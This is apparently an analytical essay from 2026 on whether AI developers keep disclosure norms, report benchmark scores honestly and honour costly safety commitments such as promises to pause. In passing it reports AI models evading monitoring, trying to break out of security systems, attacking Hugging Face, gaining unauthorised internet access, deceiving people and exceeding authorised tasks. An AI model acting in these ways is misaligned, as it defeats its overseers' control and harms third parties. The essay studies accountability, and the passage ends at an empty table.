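Some developers also get more scrutiny than others. The Midas Project, Not For Private Gain and a critics' website called *OpenAI Report Card* all follow OpenAI closely. Critics can even count a kept promise against a company. OpenAI had agreed with two state Attorneys General to appoint, by late October 2026, a second director who would sit only on its nonprofit board. Not For Private Gain listed the empty seat as a warning sign before the deadline had passed. OpenAI filled it on September 9, about six weeks early, and *OpenAI Report Card* described this as doing the bare minimum. That may be a fair view of OpenAI's governance, but in a measure of punctuality,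 the appointment counts as a kept promise.

The first correction is to record the promises a developer kept as well as those it broke, and to divide the number broken by the number that have come due. A developer with very few promises due can still have an extreme rate by luck. One simple fix is to add ten imaginary promises to each developer's record, broken at the industry's average rate. These affect the rate less as the real record grows.

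Dividing by the number of promises still lets a developer look reliable by promising almost nothing. A second measure helps, based on a standard list of disclosures that every developer could make for each major model, promised or not. The list might include a system card on launch day, a rating for each major risk, a training-data summary and a report within 15 days of any serious incident. The following example applies both measures to two invented developers, assuming that the industry as a whole breaks 15% of its promises and that the standard list comes to 40 disclosures for each developer.

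| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised disclosures that came due | 40 | 4 |
| Broken promises | 6 | 1 |
| Share broken | 15% | 25% |
| Share broken, after adding ten imaginary promises | 15% | 18% |
| Disclosures on the standard list made on time | 34 | 8 |
| Share of the standard list | 85% | 20% |

A looks six times as bad as B by raw count, but their adjusted rates are nearly the same. This is about right, because one broken promise out of four is too little evidence to call B unreliable. The last row shows that B tells the public far less, but that isn't the same as breaking a promise. The share of broken promises is probably more relevant to predicting whether a developer will keep a promise to halt. The share of the standard list disclosed matters more for whether anyone outside would find out if the developer broke that promise.

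Calculating the rates still requires judgment about what counts as one promise. OpenAI's missing tiers could be one broken promise, three (one for each release) or about nine (one for each release and each category with defined tiers). Counting decisions instead of documents seems most sensible and would give one broken promise, but outsiders often have to guess how many decisions there were.

Incidents need a different denominator, because nobody promises a certain number of them. The ideal one is the number of hours that models spent under test, but developers don't normally publish it. A count alone is nearly useless. OpenAI's 80 losses of control might mean that its tests were badly contained, that it ran far more tests than its competitors, or that it looked harder for incidents. A low count may even mean that incidents went unreported, as Finnish builders' sprained wrists may have.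 A better measure would be the share of known incidents that a developer found and disclosed before any outsider did. The Hugging Face attack counts against OpenAI on this measure, while a developer gets credit for finding an intrusion in its own logs and announcing it.

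## Is benchmark reporting honest, and can honesty be scored?

Developers usually launch a model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models. Most disputes about these tables involve real scores that mislead readers about how good the model is. Few involve invented numbers, probably because outsiders can repeat many of the tests.

### How a true score can mislead

A developer can flatter its model in several ways without reporting a false number:

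- It tests many versions of the model and publishes only the best score.
- It gives its own model many attempts at each question and rivals only one.
- It runs its model with specially adapted software and compares the result with rivals' scores on a generic setup.
- It leaves out some questions. A model that solves 270 of 500 problems scores 54%, but if the developer drops 25 of the failures, the score becomes 57%.
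- It leaves out the rivals that did better.
- It trains the model on text that includes the test questions, perhaps without knowing it.

Publishing the best score from many versions of a model misleads readers even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten versions that each have a true score of 1,300, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the developer will typically publish a score of about 1,315.

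| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the top score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions tested, but it is proportional to the error in the scores, so it is largest on short or noisy tests. A developer can remove it by testing the winner again and publishing only the second score, because the winner's luck won't carry over.

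### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 15 points above should win about 52%.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, but the rated version wasn't the one people could download. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Neowin reported that LMArena then tested the unmodified version, which ranked below rivals that were months old.

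Meta had disclosed part of this. Its announcement, which Willison also reproduces, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta hadn't said the result didn't apply to the free model. Meta replied that it tests all kinds of versions, and one of its executives denied that it had manipulated scores. That same month, Google was also using the word "experimental" to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card.

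Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later contradicted that denial. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account calls for some caution because he was openly critical of Meta as he left, but it fits what LMArena found. It would also explain why many outsiders got different results when they repeated Meta's other tests, as Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports.

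### How much private testing helps

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers, to investigate how companies used LMArena before launching models. LMArena had an unstated policy of letting a few companies, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

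These companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got about 30%. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% in one experiment, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that LMArena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than rivals' models.

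LMArena rejected the conclusions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that any company may submit as many private versions as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. According to The Decoder, LMArena also argued that if testing before release helps models match people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains from private testing. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions produced a gain of 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that this result depends entirely on how much variation they assumed, and says that a simulation of 50 identical submissions produced an effect about a tenth as large.

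The critics are probably right about identical versions. The highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 54 points. In its response, LMArena discusses ratings of 1069 and 1054 for the same model, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 25 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is only 10 to 13 points, and picking the highest of 20 scores would add about 19 to 24 points.

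LMArena argues that the 15-point difference between those ratings doesn't indicate a problem because it is within the expected noise. But a company that can submit repeatedly and publish only its best result benefits from that noise.

A gain of 100 points is more plausible if the versions differ in quality. Choosing the best one is then ordinary product development, provided the company releases that version, but Meta released a different one.

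### Who owns the exam?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Readers didn't know at the time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions from Epoch and owns them. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch holds back.

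Epoch hadn't clearly told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about this arrangement. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it said it should have insisted on being open with them, even though its contract limited what it could say. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu also acknowledges in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that it should have pushed harder for transparency from the start. Epoch also said in its comment that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

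OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3, and there is no public evidence that it did. But outsiders can't check a verbal agreement about training data, and in December 2024 they didn't know this one existed.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger setup or a different selection of problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had previewed. None of these explanations implies dishonesty, but readers would have needed to know about any such differences to interpret the 25%.

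xAI drew a less defensible comparison when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. Its chart showed Grok 3 beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on problems from a mathematics contest. Grok's top score came from taking its most common answer over 64 attempts, and the chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same method. With one attempt each, o3-mini-high did better. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those had compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

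### One model, two scores

By late 2026 the biggest differences between scores came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and determines what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing, shows how large these differences can be.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

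| Model | Adapted harness | Standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No score given | 81.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, though someone who saw only the 100% might think OpenAI had the best model for these games.

Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness compares models under identical conditions. The adapted harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

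In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had argued for its own settings. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The argument is reasonable, since OpenAI uses these settings in its products. ARC Prize replied that leaving out company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

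Models from developers other than OpenAI can make such gains too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that another harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to almost 100%.

Whether a score from an adapted harness misleads people depends mostly on how the developer describes it. ARC Prize labels scores from both adapted and standard harnesses. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two scores came from the standard harness, or that the same settings had tripled Sol's score in OpenAI's own test five weeks earlier.

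An expert could work this out, but many journalists didn't. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding one more column.

### Scores that changed after launch

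OpenAI also revised several numbers on that page within hours of publishing it. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

| Score | First version | Later that day | The next day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
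| Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol on the same problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Most of the FrontierMath scores are consistent with a 41-question test, on which Fable's ten-point drop would be a difference of only four questions.

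The Next Web quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. The changes mostly favoured Astra, but Sol's higher score on software flaws narrowed Astra's lead, and two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up. OpenAI also reversed some of the flattering changes within a day, so haste seems at least as likely an explanation as intent. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed when they revise a score, which would take them very little effort.

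OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.9% on the launch page. ARC Prize's results include both scores, at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI states on its page that it reports the maximum at any effort, so it probably just switched to the better level. The six levels average 98.3%, so choosing the best one added less than two points over the average. But ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so nobody can tell whether that level is better or scored higher by chance.

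### Giving up on a test

A model can also do well on a benchmark because it has seen the questions before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To check for earlier exposure, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. Still, OpenAI published these much lower scores even though nobody had required it to produce them.

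In February 2026 OpenAI went further and abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test it had helped create. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These are good reasons to abandon a benchmark, but the decision is weaker evidence of honesty, because a developer loses little by dropping a test on which it can no longer stand out. Dropping a test while holding a large lead on it would be more convincing.

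### A score for honest reporting

A simple measure of a developer's honesty would have two parts. The first is the mean gap between its reported results and those of independent testers. The second is the share of its results that it publishes with full settings, including the exact model version, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and any questions it left out.

The gaps between reported and repeated results need to keep their plus and minus signs. Suppose two developers each report six results, and an outsider repeats all of them. A plus sign means the developer's figure was more flattering than the outsider's.

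| | Gaps in points | Average size | Mean gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | +4, -3, +1, -4, +3, -1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Developer B | +4, +3, +1, +4, +3, +1 | 2.7 | +2.7 |

Both developers' results are off by the same amount on average. A's errors go in both directions, as honest errors should, but all six of B's favour B. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six favouring the developer would be 1 in 64. The missing 4s in company earnings were suspicious for the same reason.

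A positive mean gap doesn't prove dishonesty, though. Outsiders often use a generic harness, which tends to lower everyone's scores, so comparing a developer's mean gap with the industry average is fairer than comparing it with zero. Rerunning each test under both the developer's stated settings and standard ones also helps. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the gap is 0 with OpenAI's settings and 37.2 points with the standard ones. OpenAI's reported score was therefore reproducible, but it depended so much on the harness that readers needed to know which one was used.

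The measure should cover leads over other models as well as scores, since developers also choose which results to report for rival models. OpenAI's launch table gave Astra a lead of 92.1 points over Sol, compared with 54.9 on the standard harness. Checking leads would also have flagged xAI's chart.

### What the score would miss

A model that trained on a test's questions will do just as well when the test is repeated, so only unseen questions, such as the 50 that Epoch holds back, can reveal the training. Outsiders also can't repeat tests that a developer keeps private. Reuel and Hardy found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test.

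The measure also would not count benchmarks and rivals that a developer leaves out, or give the developer credit for including results that make it look bad. For example, OpenAI's launch page shows Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

Independent testing can also be expensive. ARC Prize's six runs of Astra on the standard harness cost about $240,000 in total, so fair reporting isn't always as cheap to check as a small norm should be. But checking whether a developer has published its settings costs almost nothing, and anyone could start now.

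A developer may prefer low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so outsiders should also check whether it runs those tests with a harness as strong as the one it uses for its advertised scores. OpenAI did well on at least one point here, since it ran Astra on ExploitBench without the safeguards its customers get and published the perfect score.

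## Which costly commitments have come due, and were they kept?

Server logs, system card dates and benchmark scores show fairly well how developers treat small norms. To find out whether that record predicts anything, you also need to know how they have treated their costly commitments. There are few cases, and they are easy to misread, because whether a developer pauses training or continues doesn't by itself show whether it kept a promise.

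### Coding a promise

Suppose a neighbour promises to repay you on Friday if his bonus arrives by then. To record what he does, you need to answer four questions:

1. Did he make the promise before he had to act on it?
2. Did the bonus arrive?
3. Did he pay?
4. Did he change the terms, and was that before or after the bonus arrived?

If the bonus arrives and he repays you, he has **kept** the promise. If it arrives and he doesn't repay you, he has **broken** it, even if he announces new terms on Saturday. If he tells you on Wednesday, before any bonus arrives, that he will now repay you only if his brother does too, he has **revised** it. If the bonus never arrives, the promise is **never tested**.

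A costly safety commitment by an AI developer usually comes due when a model reaches a threshold. Keeping it means accepting a delay, losing a sale or spending computing power on safety.

Several of the pauses in 2026 were new decisions that no earlier promise required. They may reflect well on the developers, but we learn little from them about whether those developers keep their word, so they need a separate list. Pauses that somebody else imposes don't count either. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic's compliance with that order is no evidence about whether it keeps voluntary promises.

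The rule's one serious weakness is that outsiders usually learn about the trigger from the developer. If a developer finds that its model is over a threshold, then rewrites the threshold and publishes the new text without disclosing the finding, outsiders will record the breach as a revision. Likewise, "never tested" means only that nobody outside the developer has seen the trigger occur.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

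In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date on the problem over the next four years. The promise gave outsiders an unusually good test because it included a number and required OpenAI to give up something valuable.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

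The promise was unconditional, so it came due immediately, and OpenAI never changed the text. It therefore looks broken, though this is uncertain because the four years don't end until July 2027 and other OpenAI teams also work on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). The promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a growing share. If OpenAI now has ten times as much as in July 2023, the whole pledge comes to 2% of the current total, and OpenAI could plausibly have used that much on alignment in other teams. It has never published an account that would show whether it kept the promise.

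### Two readings of one sentence

The next case depended on how a commitment was worded. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

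OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

If high cyber ability is enough by itself to trigger the promise, the promise counts as broken, because OpenAI didn't put the safeguards in place. If the trigger has two parts, the promise counts as untested, because only one of them occurred.

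The Midas Project's reading seems more natural. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework lists these safeguards at the High level without mentioning autonomy. The timing also counts against OpenAI. It could easily have clarified the sentence before it had a model at the High level, but it did so on release day and chose the reading that allowed the release.

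OpenAI's own reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it has no definitive way to do. It relies instead on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the rule may just have been badly drafted. But a promise will rarely force a developer to act if the developer can't reliably measure what triggers it.

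### Astra reaches the Critical level

The same framework has a higher level, Critical, which an OpenAI model reached in the summer of 2026. This is the best test so far of a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In one expert assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

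OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then released the model on September 3, with the most advanced cyber abilities available at first only to a small group of testers. It had some evidence that the protections worked:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
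- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- OpenAI added automatic monitoring whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

The natural code for the release is "kept". OpenAI had made the promise in advance, and when the trigger occurred, it accepted weeks of delay, spent computing power and restricted the product. It didn't rewrite the threshold to let Astra through.

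It is uncertain, though, because the framework still had no written safeguards for the Critical level, so OpenAI was judging its protections against a standard it hadn't published. OpenAI concluded that its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's general test. One of those protections was monitoring, which Astra had sometimes evaded in tests.

The record on development is less clear. The Future of Life Institute lists a halt to development among the framework's measures at the Critical level. OpenAI stopped some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI said new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It mostly kept its promise if the promise was to stop until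 those requirements existed, but not if it was to stop all development.

OpenAI also decided when the trigger occurred. It had said earlier in the summer that Astra might be Critical, and it confirmed the rating only after weeks of further tests. Even a sincere developer can end up confirming a rating at a time that suits it.

### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 overlapped with the Astra delays but had a different cause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. Astra was not involved in the attack, and OpenAI presented the two-week pause as a response to the incident, not as something its framework required.

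The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Both pauses must have been expensive, and OpenAI seems to have decided on each at the time, not to keep an earlier commitment. They are evidence that OpenAI will stop for about two weeks when something has visibly failed. Keeping a promise to halt is harder, because a developer has to act on test results before anything has gone wrong, and may have to stop for months. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. California had been investigating it for weeks by the time of the second pause, which may have been a response to enforcement.

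GPT-6.1 Astra is a more informative case because no outside victim was involved. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

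Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must pass before staff can use it. That comes close to a promise not to release a model that fails, but OpenAI hadn't published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company could have said in advance that GPT-6.1 would fail. It is also hard to estimate how much OpenAI gave up. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two. Still, OpenAI gave up a product launch because it didn't like its test results, which is what keeping a promise to halt would look like on a small scale.

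### What did Anthropic delay?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing AI development, and news reports disagreed about what he had announced. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's release, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in releases. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, wrote that the six-week delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

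They were describing different parts of the same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which covers three separate delays.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Amodei's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models |
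| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

The six-week delay applies to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He added that the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one.

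The higher standard was new, so the pretraining delay did not fulfill an earlier commitment. The release delay is harder to classify. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already commits the company to maintain or improve its protections against the use of its models to make weapons, so weak classifiers might have required a delay anyway. But Amodei presented all of these steps as voluntary.

Acting before an incident is more impressive than acting after one, but Anthropic had other reasons to want good publicity. It had gone public 11 days earlier. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day, and a coalition of critics had just declared it was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. If investors reward delays, even a developer that cares only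 about money might choose one, though one morning's share price is weak evidence that they do. Anthropic also seems to be giving something up. Amodei noted that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much work stopped. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would use its computers for the next stage of training anyway. The staff transfers that Amodei described are harder to explain as part of a normal training schedule. He said Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

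Anthropic made a second promise in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed it to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it follows its own commitments. About a month later, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic clearly kept this promise, although letting six people in is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a model. If those six can see the training schedule, they could also report whether pretraining really stopped, which may help to answer the commenter.

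Amodei made another promise in November, that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. He wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The promise hasn't come due yet, but it should soon, and then again with each major model. It will demand more of Anthropic than publishing a system card but less than a halt, so it could fill part of the gap between small norms and very large ones.

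In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic had earlier reversed a broader ban on military work, so the limits it kept were the ones left after that reversal. Mowshowitz (2026) writes more generally, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

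### Four weaker promises to pause

Anthropic had removed its best-known promise nine months before it paused in November, so the pause doesn't count as keeping that promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with a weaker commitment that depends partly on whether Anthropic judges itself to be leading the AI race.

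In July the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

- **Anthropic** may now weigh how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' when it decides whether to go ahead. If that comparison plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve.
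- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models. It must acknowledge the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the others'. The clause dates from April 2025.
- **Google DeepMind** promised in 2024 to put a model on hold, or take other protective steps, if the model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The institute's reviewers concluded that later versions had effectively voided this.
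- **Meta** had promised to stop developing a model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. One reviewer found that it had backslid too, but the Index gives few details.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers are also advocates. That is a reason to be careful with their verdict that the changes "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Their advocacy matters less for the basic finding, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions.

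There is no public sign that any of the four had crossed the relevant threshold before it changed the text, so each counts as "revised" under the rule. Anthropic's timing is a little uncomfortable, because six weeks after the revision it published evidence that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system. It may well have known in February that such a model was coming. In its favour, it didn't use its new freedom to sell Mythos to everyone, and it waited until June to release to the public a version with more safeguards.

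Anthropic's main argument for the revision was that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. In his November essay, Amodei also called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

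A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this argument with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company gets there first and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet because it mostly gives the rival the lead.

OpenAI's clause suggests a slightly different argument, about marginal risk. If a competitor already sells a model that helps criminals break into banks, withholding a second one does little to protect the banks.

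These arguments are reasonable up to a point, but each developer makes the comparison for itself. If Anthropic believes the odds of a good outcome are 80% with Anthropic ahead and 60% with OpenAI ahead, and OpenAI believes the reverse, neither will stop, and at least one of them is wrong. The marginal argument also lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposed pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company committed to go first, and a promise with so many conditions is almost impossible to break.

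### Can a developer revise a promise responsibly?

There is a decent case for letting developers revise their safety commitments. The first safety frameworks were guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and some of the guesses were bound to be wrong. A developer that openly drops a promise also treats the public better than one that quietly ignores it, because governments and customers then know to stop relying on it. Revisions can also add commitments. Anthropic's current policy includes a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, which the Future of Life Institute considers an improvement.

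The usual reply is that a promise a developer can revise at will doesn't bind it. People ask for a promise to halt because they expect the developer may not want to halt when the time comes. If the developer can change the text then, the promise shows only what it intended at the time of writing.

In the earlier model of sincere and opportunistic developers, the opportunist valued its reputation at 10, so it broke any promise that required giving up more than 10. Suppose it can also revise promises openly, and each revision lowers the value of its reputation by only 3. It will then keep the promises that require giving up less than 3 and revise the rest before they come due. It will never break a promise, so its record will look perfect to anyone who counts only broken promises.

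A revision is therefore evidence, but its strength depends on how often honest developers revise too. Suppose an opportunist revises a costly promise 80% of the time, and you start out thinking a developer is equally likely to be sincere or an opportunist. If sincere developers revise 20% of the time, one revision lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 20%. If they revise half the time because the whole field is new, it falls only to 38%. (These percentages are invented.)

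Advance notice would make revisions easier to trust. If a change applied only to models whose training began at least six months later, a developer couldn't use it to loosen the requirements for a model that was about to cross a threshold. SB 53 doesn't require this, since it lets developers announce a change after making it.

The direction of the changes also matters, because honest corrections should sometimes make a framework stricter, just as honest errors in benchmark scores should sometimes make a model look worse. In February Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, and in November it raised its standard for training. OpenAI tightened its requirements after the summer's incidents, so neither company has moved in only one direction. But Amodei wrote that he hopes to formalise Anthropic's new steps "over time", and until then Anthropic can drop the higher standard without revising any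 document.

On balance, the reply is convincing about promises to halt but much less so about the rest of a framework. A developer can replace an outdated test or a clumsy schedule with little loss, but a promise to halt is only worth something if the developer keeps it even after changing its mind.

### The record so far

A question mark in the table means a reasonable person could choose a different code. The table leaves out OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's pretraining delay, because no earlier promise clearly required them.

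| Promise | Did the trigger occur? | Did the developer pay? | Did the text change? | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
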